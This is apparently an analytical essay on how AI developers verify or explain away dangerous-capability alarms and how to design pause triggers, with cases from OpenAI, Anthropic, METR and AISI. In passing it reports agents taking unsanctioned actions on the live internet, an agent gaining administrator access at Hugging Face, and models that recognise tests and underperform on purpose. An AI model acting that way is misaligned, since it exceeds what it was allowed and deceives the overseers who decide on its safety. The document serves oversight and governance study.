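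### When the check is itself dangerous

The tests that most closely resemble a real attack can also do damage. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 cases between 25 and 28 July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, out of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, a model tried to solve its challenge by attacking through an open-source project, and approached the project's maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

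A company investigating a hacking alarm can avoid much of this danger by copying real software onto isolated machines. The model can then attack the same code an attacker would face without harming anyone outside the company. But any flaws it finds also exist in the software people use. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system and the details of the attacks to keep others from using them before the developers had fixed the flaws. This was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the most important test in the investigation.

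Testers cannot check a biology result on an isolated copy. The most direct test of whether a model can help design a dangerous virus would be to make the virus, which no responsible tester would do. OpenAI uses harmless substitutes instead. In one test, Astra had to predict the results of experiments that academic researchers had already done with virus particles that could not reproduce. It scored at most 0.45, below the alert line of 0.75. In another test, it had to predict how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve.

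These substitute tests create very little new danger, but they may require different skills from the real task. OpenAI acknowledges that its experiments are less relevant to the threat than the design problem they stand in for. It also finds the alert lines difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of the lines on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level in biology. That is a good reason to think it is below that level, but it is much less direct evidence than a break-in on an isolated computer.

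As a precaution, OpenAI still treats Astra as dangerous in biology at the High level, but writes that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Such studies are slow, as the 2025 trial with 153 novices was, and they have to leave out the steps that would make the result dangerous.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for evaluations of the most capable models to be internally valid (the result is sound within the test), externally valid (the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do elsewhere) and reproducible (other people can get the same result).

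Most of the eight checks fit under these headings. The Code's examples of ways to show internal validity include rerunning tests under different conditions, inspecting transcripts, keeping test data out of training, grading blind, and measuring or reducing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Expert attempts on real targets mainly check external validity, and outside testing mainly checks reproducibility. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

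These standards apply to evaluations in general. A company that followed them would run better tests before an alarm, which takes less work than finding the mistakes afterwards. They give less guidance on what to do with a surprising result, such as which check to run first or how much weight to give two tests that share a grader.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, partly explains how to verify an alarm. OpenAI checks a worrying score against evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert attempts to misuse the model and third-party evaluations, and then makes a "holistic judgment".

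OpenAI followed this approach with Astra when it looked beyond the perfect ExploitBench score. But the framework doesn't commit the company to fresh test items, blind regrading or a minimum number of independent tests. Staff could skip any of these and still describe their decision as holistic. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its verdict, especially a decision to stand down, could publish its list of checks before the next alarm and report the result of each check afterwards.

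## Explaining an alarm away: the threshold for automated AI research

Nearly every check on an alarm can give staff a sound reason to revise a worrying result downward, and a company that wants a lower result can use the same reasons. It can attribute a rise in capability to a harmless cause, replace the test that raised the alarm, redraw the threshold, or wait for better data. Each of these steps is sometimes justified, so it is hard to tell whether a company is correcting an error or avoiding a result it doesn't want.

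All four came up between February and November 2026 over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company had a large stake in whether its models had passed it. Its two remaining promises to delay apply only to models past this threshold, and on 26 October it filed to list its shares, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

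### What counts as crossing it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be capable of replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The other is a doubled pace of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

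Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years give 81×. To reach 81× in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27×, which normally takes three years. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

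### Asking the staff

A staff survey avoids some of the faults of a benchmark. The respondents use the model for the work that the threshold describes, so no answer key can leak and nobody has to guess whether a test task resembles a real one. Anthropic relied partly on such a survey when it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

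In May, METR (2026) published a review of that argument and found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

That mistake was small, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and one answer makes some difference in a survey of 20 people. A single "yes" instead of none raises the upper end of the 95% confidence interval from 16% to 24%.

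A larger problem was that the argument focused on full automation. A model that made every researcher five times faster but replaced nobody could get a unanimous "no" to a question about replacement. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could also be dangerous.

METR still accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, because it had run its own evaluations since the model's release and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. Based on the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the conclusion did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

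Survey staff sometimes go back to people who gave surprising answers, which is reasonable because a respondent may have misread the question. But if they go back only to those who said the model could replace a researcher, the number of such answers can only fall. Regrading only the exercises a model passed creates the same bias. A company that wants an accurate count would also question a sample of the people who said no, and publish the figures from before and after the follow-up.

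*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. By October, they thought on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that personal speed is a poor guide to how fast the company can build a better model, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

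Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the polls more seriously. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra starts from the estimate that AI has made algorithmic progress two to three times faster, and asks how much faster researchers would have to work to produce that. The answer depends on how much of the progress comes from their labour and how much from computing power for experiments:

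speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithmic progress)^(1/a)

Here, a is the weight given to labour, from 0 to 1. Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight, so a is 0.5 and researchers have to work four to nine times faster. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the required speedup to perhaps ten times, close to the 12 times that staff reported.

The match is weaker support than it looks, because the result depends heavily on a. For algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times faster, researchers have to be about 21 times faster if a is 0.3, about 6 times faster if it is 0.5, and 3.7 times faster if it is 0.7. Almost any answer from the staff would have fitted some reasonable value of a. A survey can count for or against an alarm only if the company says beforehand what answer would mean that the threshold had been met.

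### Redrawing the line

Thresholds are sometimes badly worded, and a company that discovers this should fix them. "Dramatic acceleration" means little without a number. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research first among the policy changes since February.

Some parts of the wording in force since July make an alarm easier to raise. They cover acceleration well short of full automation, let the company act on what it expects, and require only that AI be a plausible cause. Other parts make it harder, especially the comparison with the fastest earlier stretch of progress and the rule that doubled productivity isn't enough. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after this version took effect, which is fairly good evidence that nobody designed the wording to keep the threshold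 out of reach.

Outsiders can judge a new wording only if they know what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers tell them. Zhu collected public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

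Developers' accounts did not give the direction or substance of 64% of the material changes. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the commitment or the group it belonged to. The other half, 30% of all material changes, did not appear in the account at all. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

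Leaving a change out doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide it, since the people who write a changelog may record the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest. Zhu points out that this would explain incomplete changelogs, but not why they omit weakening changes more often than others. An organisation that says one thing publicly and does another would produce that pattern.

The size of the gap is uncertain. A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded the entries independently. Zhu's corrections mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which lowered the 30% figure. The rates also depend on how finely one divides a policy into commitments.

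Anthropic does better than most on this measure. It has published a redline, a copy with every change marked, for each revision from version 2.2 onward. Zhu traced the full revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline showed all five, but a reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed one and learned too little about another. Readers of a redline still have to work out which of its many marks matter.

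The best sign that a company revised a threshold for its own convenience is that it did so after a worrying result, when it could know whether the new wording would clear the model. Sometimes, though, the result itself shows that the old wording was bad, and it would make little sense to wait for another model before fixing it. The company can then judge the model under both wordings and publish both verdicts. If the model crosses only the old threshold, readers will know that the decision depends on the rewording.

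### Replacing the instrument

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic still judged that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

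Replacing a saturated test is sensible, but the company should keep the old test's warning in force until the new measure gives a reason to lift it. Many of these tests are rule-out tests, which can't clear a model that gets nearly everything right, so the old test's last result was a warning. If the company retires the test and treats the question as open again, it dismisses that warning without answering it. The company can also run both measures on several earlier models to check that a low score on the new one doesn't simply come from a stricter scale.

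Because the task-based tests are no longer informative, the argument has to rely more on the pace of progress. The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Analysts plot each model's score against its date, fit one line to the models from before October 2025 and another to those since, and compare the slopes.

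The result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, someone could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. That argument no longer works when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how much METR's estimate changed with the choice of data and method.

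| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with recent internal models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

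METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

This table could support almost any verdict. A company could publish only the 1.4, or a critic only the 2.9, and either would be reporting a real result. The width of the interval doesn't settle the matter, because it covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of models. Readers need the whole range, which METR published, to see how much the answer depends on the method.

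### An estimate just below two

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public August report as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR was able to read, was less reassuring. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

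METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's own example, where a normal year brings a gain of 9×, a year at 1.97 times the normal pace brings about 76×, and a year at double the pace brings 81×. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

If the uncertainty around Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 had been symmetric, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was two or more would have been about 46%. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, so its own probability must have been lower, though not negligible.

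In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

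"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore probably true, but it led readers to think the company was further from the threshold than the company itself believed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to withhold detailed figures, which could show competitors how to speed up, but "roughly two" would tell them almost nothing more than "less than two" does.

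Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to publish. It would therefore be unfair to call the company's whole report evasive, though a company that is candid about most things can still round a number in its own favour.

### Crediting another cause

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. For example, a company may hire more people, buy more computing power or find a better training method. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration, though it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

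METR's investigation supports much of this account. METR found that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guessed that by October 2026, about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

Under the policy, this split can determine whether the threshold is met. One of the two baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and hiring raises that pace. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace is only 1.67 times that baseline. On this reading, the threshold isn't met, even though progress has doubled and AI is the main reason.

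The other baseline can move too. If AI contributed little to the faster progress of 2025, and that stretch lasted for three generations of models, it could count as the fastest progress without AI. Suppose, for example, that an index normally rose by 10 points a year but by 15 points a year during that stretch. A doubled pace would then mean 30 points a year instead of 20. The more of the acceleration a company attributes to causes other than AI, the harder it can become to raise the next alarm.

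Cotra, by contrast, reads the policy as comparing today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On that reading, Cotra concludes from METR's public findings that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. People who accept the same measurements can therefore disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed because they read the baseline differently.

An explanation that attributes faster progress to something other than automated AI research should come with a prediction. If a one-off improvement in training caused the jump, progress should return to its old pace. If hiring caused it, the pace should follow the number of researchers. After seeing Anthropic's newer unreleased models, METR thought a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, which counts against the one-off explanation. A company is explaining an alarm away if it keeps its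 explanation after the prediction fails, or switches to a new one each time another model shows unusually fast progress.

### Waiting for lagging data

One model is not enough to show a trend, so a company has a good statistical reason to wait for more. But each new score on the index comes from research that has already happened. If AI is speeding up that research, a company that waits for three more models may get its answer when the models are already doing much of the research.

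In a share filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, in an amended filing, it added that this had already happened. According to Rijo, it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A company that waits in good faith can name the date or the number of new models after which it will decide, and take precautions in the meantime. It can also look at evidence that arrives earlier, such as how much of the research work its models do. METR recommended in May that Anthropic report more of these leading indicators. Open-ended waiting is more suspicious, particularly if the company keeps using the model for research.

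METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that an outside group can learn a lot this way, though little of it may reach the public. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks working with internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

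The redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and had sole control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument, but publication would have let other people see whether Anthropic had chosen the convenient interpretation each time.

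Four days after METR published its findings, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. The next day, 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a second amended filing that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Zinner, and not on anything it had observed in current models.

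The two statements are compatible. The card is about one model, while the determination is about where the company's research is heading, and the policy allows a determination to rest on what the company expects as well as what it has observed. Acting on a forecast also avoids the delay of waiting for a trend to show up in finished models.

But the two documents had different purposes. A company has a reason to present a model as below a threshold when launching it, and a reason to warn investors early when selling shares, so that they can't later complain that it hid a risk. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where people who follow AI safety would have looked for it.

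Outsiders can't check this alarm any better than they could check the earlier assurances. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". One question is whether its promises to delay, which apply to models past the threshold, bind it when it has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it.

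## Designing a pause trigger

Anthropic could choose how to interpret its threshold for automated AI research after it had seen the results. A company gives up some of that freedom when it adopts a pause trigger, a rule that sets in advance which evidence will stop training, internal use or release. The rule has to work even if the grader is broken, and even if staff badly want to launch and would welcome evidence that the grader is broken.

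### How many tests have to agree

Suppose a company runs three tests of the same ability. Each test flags 10% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. The company could pause after one positive result, or wait for two or three.

If one positive is enough, a safe model avoids a false alarm only when all three tests get it right, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore 27.1%. A dangerous model gets through only if all three tests miss it, a chance of 0.1³ = 0.1%. Requiring three positives swaps these two figures. If the company requires two, it makes a mistake only when at least two tests are wrong:

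3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8%, for false alarms and misses alike.

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. With tests this accurate, a negative result cancels a positive one, so two positives and a negative count the same as a single positive. If 5% of models are dangerous, two positives and a negative justify a pause when a missed alarm is more than 2.1 times as harmful as a false one. One positive and two negatives leave only a 0.6% chance of danger, so they justify a pause only when a missed alarm is more than 171 times as harmful. The two-of-three rule is therefore right when the ratio is between 2.1 and 171, which includes the factor of fifty in the earlier examples.

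If there is also a 5% chance that a shared fault, such as a grader that accepts blank answers, trips all three tests at once, the false-alarm rate under the two-of-three rule rises from 2.8% to about 7.7% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028). A shared fault can also make all three tests miss a dangerous capability, for instance if the model recognises them and underperforms on purpose.

| Positives required | False alarms, independent tests | Misses, independent tests | False alarms with a 5% chance that a flaw trips all three | Misses with a 5% chance that a flaw silences all three |
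|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 30.7% |

The tests' shared flaw distorts the lowest estimated error rates the most. A company that pauses after a positive result on any test might think it misses one dangerous model in a thousand when it actually misses one in twenty.

Voting also treats all tests as equally informative, which they rarely are. Two low quiz scores would have been a poor reason to ignore Astra's break-in to a well-defended browser. A sensible trigger would start a pause after one piece of very strong evidence and use voting only for quick tests of similar quality.

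The tests also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI's three hacking tests for GPT-5.3-Codex covered different parts of an attack, and a model had to pass all three to reach the High level. If each test had independently missed 10% of dangerous models, that rule would have missed 27% of them.

### Spurious trips and a disabled warning

This way of thinking comes from industrial safety. In a chemical plant, an automatic system may close a valve when sensors detect dangerously high pressure. Engineers call an unwanted shutdown a spurious trip. It interrupts production and can be dangerous, because restarting a plant is one of the riskier parts of running it. A common compromise is two-out-of-three voting, which shuts the plant down when at least two of three sensors detect danger, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent a necessary one.

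Engineers call a fault that hits several sensors together, such as ice in a pipe that three pressure gauges share, a common-cause failure. To allow for such faults, they estimate a "beta factor", the share of a sensor's failures that have a common cause. The international standard IEC 61508 includes a method that typically gives 1% to 10% for sensors. In the example above, the shared flaw causes about a third of each test's false alarms. That share would be high for a chemical plant, but it may not be for AI tests that use the same scaffold and grader.

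Engineers usually address this by mixing different kinds of sensor, such as pressure and temperature sensors. An AI company can similarly vary its graders and scaffolds, but it can't estimate error rates as precisely. Engineers can draw on failure records from large numbers of similar sensors, whereas the 10% error rates used here are invented and a company's own figures would be partly guesswork.

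Plants also need a rule for when a sensor is out of service. Operators can count the missing sensor as a vote to shut down, so that one vote from the other two is enough, or they can leave it out and require both of the others. An AI company faces the same choice when it discards a contaminated test. Counting the discarded test as positive gives 19% false alarms and 1% misses, while leaving it out gives 1% false alarms and 19% misses. Suppose two of three tests were positive and staff discard one of the positives. The alarm then stands only if the discarded test still counts as positive, so a company that hasn't chosen a rule beforehand can cancel an alarm by finding fault with a single test.

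One air accident shows the danger of dealing with false alarms by switching the warning off. In August 1997, a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Radar software on the ground could warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but it had produced many false warnings, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had set it to ignore almost the whole area the radar covered. In its 2000 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed mainly the crew, but listed the disabled warning as a contributing cause. If the system had been working, controllers would have had about a minute's notice.

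The false warnings were a real problem, but the FAA's remedy was far broader than the fault and had no end date. A company that finds a fault in a hacking test can make the same mistake if it stops all testing for hacking ability until a replacement is built, without setting a deadline for building one.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI already has a pause trigger that assumes an alarm is real until staff show otherwise. In June 2026, its on-call staff let an evaluation continue despite a warning. Under a rule OpenAI announced that August, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

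The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass concerns to slower automated investigators, which examine its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, so a pause should follow within about an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first foothold to administrator-level access. A response within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt them if the monitoring had detected their activity.

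The rule's main strength is that uncertainty leads to a pause, so staff can't keep a run going by failing to reach a conclusion. However, OpenAI doesn't define "conclusively" or explain whether one team can insist on a pause when the other two disagree. The research team may also be judging an alert about its own experiment. If most alerts turn out to be false, staff may start to treat the half hour as a formality.

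Capability alarms take longer to check than security alerts. Logs will often show whether the event behind a security alert happened, but checking a capability alarm means finding out what a model could do in conditions that nobody may have tried yet. To check Astra, OpenAI had to build a new test, and the attack on the browser alone took 41 hours of running time. If staff had only 30 minutes to disprove an alarm, almost every capability alarm would lead to a full pause. They can, however, restrict a model's access within 30 minutes and investigate afterwards.

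### A small first response and a larger second one

OpenAI's reaction to the break-in is a good example of a broad first response that was easy to undo. According to OpenAI, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. When it later moved Astra's paused work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which makes sense because that research may help end the restrictions.

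In the earlier cost example, a $60 million delay that prevented an average of $3 billion in harm was worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger. If tighter access controls cost $3 million and prevented half as much harm, they would be worthwhile above about a 0.2% chance. The company could impose the controls after one positive test and fully pause only after a second, independent test was also positive.

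A company that restricts access first may never move to a full pause, because managers can show that they have acted and a pause can then look excessive. The access controls may also be too weak for the threat. For example, they would do little good if a thief had already copied the model's weights. The trigger should therefore include the condition for a full pause, and the person who wants the model released shouldn't decide whether that condition has been met.

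The company could also keep restrictions in place by default until someone disproves the alarm or the company builds safeguards good enough for the danger it suspects, as OpenAI did before it released Astra. Without the second option, a false alarm might last forever, because nobody can prove that a strong model lacks an ability. OpenAI already asks its advisory group to review a report on a model's safeguards alongside the one on its capabilities. The default is harsh only when no adequate safeguard exists, which is also when wrongly dismissing the alarm would do the most harm.

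A deadline keeps the investigation from dragging on, but if the restrictions lapse when it passes, a company can end them by investigating slowly. If the larger response begins instead, the company has a reason to finish on time. Thirty days would have been enough for the Astra investigation, which took 25, but far too few for a biology alarm that depended on a laboratory trial. Staff facing a deadline might also choose a quick test over a good one. Someone outside the project could have the power to extend the deadline, keeping the restrictions in place and recording the reason.

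### Rules for standing down

A company can also write down beforehand what would justify dismissing an alarm. It might accept "the model had access to the answers" only if a rerun without the answers scored below the threshold, and "the test was unrealistic" only if staff had made that complaint before the run. OpenAI does something related in its public governance framework. When it judges a model's risks acceptable, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

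No list of grounds for ending a pause will cover every fault. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a variable name gave away part of the answer, and few people would have thought to list that fault in advance. If staff could use only the listed grounds, they might have to continue a pause after they knew the alarm was false. It would be better to allow other grounds but set stricter requirements for using them, such as a new test and approval from someone outside the team.

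Standing down from an alarm should require stronger evidence than raising one. Suppose each retest independently misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one clean retest is enough to clear a model and staff can retest up to five times, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of being cleared (1 − 0.9⁵). If staff must commit to exactly two retests and both must be clean, that chance falls to 1%, and about 81% of safe models still pass.

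The bar for ending a pause should be higher than the bar for starting one, even though in theory the cost rule gives the same response to a 3% chance of danger whether the estimate is rising or falling. An estimate made during a pause deserves less trust because the people making it usually want the pause to end. A mistaken stand-down is also less likely to be discovered than a false alarm, because it ends the investigation that might have exposed the error.

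A company could publish a log of dismissed alarms, with the date, the test, the reason for each dismissal and the name of the official who approved it. When stronger evidence arrived, staff could review old entries and count how many dismissals had been wrong. If 2 of 40 dismissed alarms turned out to be real, the estimated error rate would be 5%, above the 2% line. The 95% interval would run from about 1% to 17%, so 40 entries would give only a rough answer, but companies currently publish nothing comparable.

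A log could help attackers if it included details of a hacking test, and a list of embarrassing alarms might discourage staff from raising new ones. Companies could publish short entries after a delay and show the full versions to an outside evaluator. This would protect sensitive details, but METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions suggests that readers would have to accept much of the log without being able to check it.

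### Who may dismiss an alarm

At the leading companies, senior management usually decides whether to pause. Managers have the fullest information and can act within hours, which matters if a model is attacking someone. But they lose the most from a delay, and their pay and reputation may depend on the launch.

A board is less involved in a launch than management, but it gets most of its information from management. OpenAI's board can reverse its leaders' decisions. OpenAI (2025) says the board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. That power doesn't obviously extend to training, which OpenAI may have to halt at its Critical level.

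An outside evaluator has less to gain from a launch but depends on the company for access. If METR or a similar group could veto a stand-down, companies might choose evaluators who rarely used the veto. Evaluators can also be slow, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed. Unlike an evaluator, a government can overrule a company and require its competitors to stop too. But officials may lack the staff to judge a disputed test, and a government that wants the model for its own military or intelligence agencies also has a conflict of interest.

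One way to design the trigger is to make it easier to start a response than to dismiss an alarm. The head of safety, the head of security or the board's committee could each start the first response alone. Dismissing a top-level alarm would require both the chief executive and someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. If each would wrongly dismiss 10% of real alarms, and they judged independently, both would wrongly dismiss only 1% of them. But if they relied on the same misleading memo, they would make the same mistake. The second person therefore needs direct access to the transcripts and the staff who raised the alarm.

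Giving someone a veto creates a bias in the other direction. A person who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay may refuse to approve any stand-down. The deadline and the log put some pressure on that person too, since others could see a long record of pauses over harmless models.

### What policies and laws require

Most published policies are much less definite than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a review from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

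Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company could raise its score to 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

The scores involve judgement and measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Several companies have also revised their policies since the review. Even so, readers usually can't tell from these documents whether a particular result would stop a particular model, which makes it hard to accuse a company of ignoring its own trigger.

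California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses thresholds to identify catastrophic risks and how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, though a worrying test score alone does not count as one. They have 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

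SB 53 doesn't set a capability threshold, require a pause or specify who may dismiss an alarm. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to pause within 30 minutes is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. The fine is also small compared with the $60 million cost of the hypothetical delay, so it would probably deter a company less than bad publicity would.

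The EU goes further, because companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That is close to a pause trigger, although the company makes the judgement. The Code also calls for measurable risk tiers. OpenAI describes its tiers for hacking as measurable, but the top tier repeats the word "many" from its Critical threshold without defining it. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but that power is of little use when an alarm goes off during training.

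The main national agreement in the United States is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House in September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to make the terms binding.

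### Earlier plans for stopping

Researchers had already proposed firmer triggers. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out a simple form. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay development or release if it needs more time to prepare them. Karnofsky called such abilities tripwires. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published the same year, suggested some candidates, along with demanding tests that would closely resemble the real task.

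Tripwires let a company continue ordinary work while committing to burdensome measures against a danger that may never appear. They work best if people can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results are the main evidence against relying on tripwires, but they also support using Karnofsky's more demanding tests.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, addresses competition more directly. Under their scheme, when a developer's model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, that developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work too. They all resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. The companies could coordinate voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor, or under a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement among competitors might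 raise antitrust problems.

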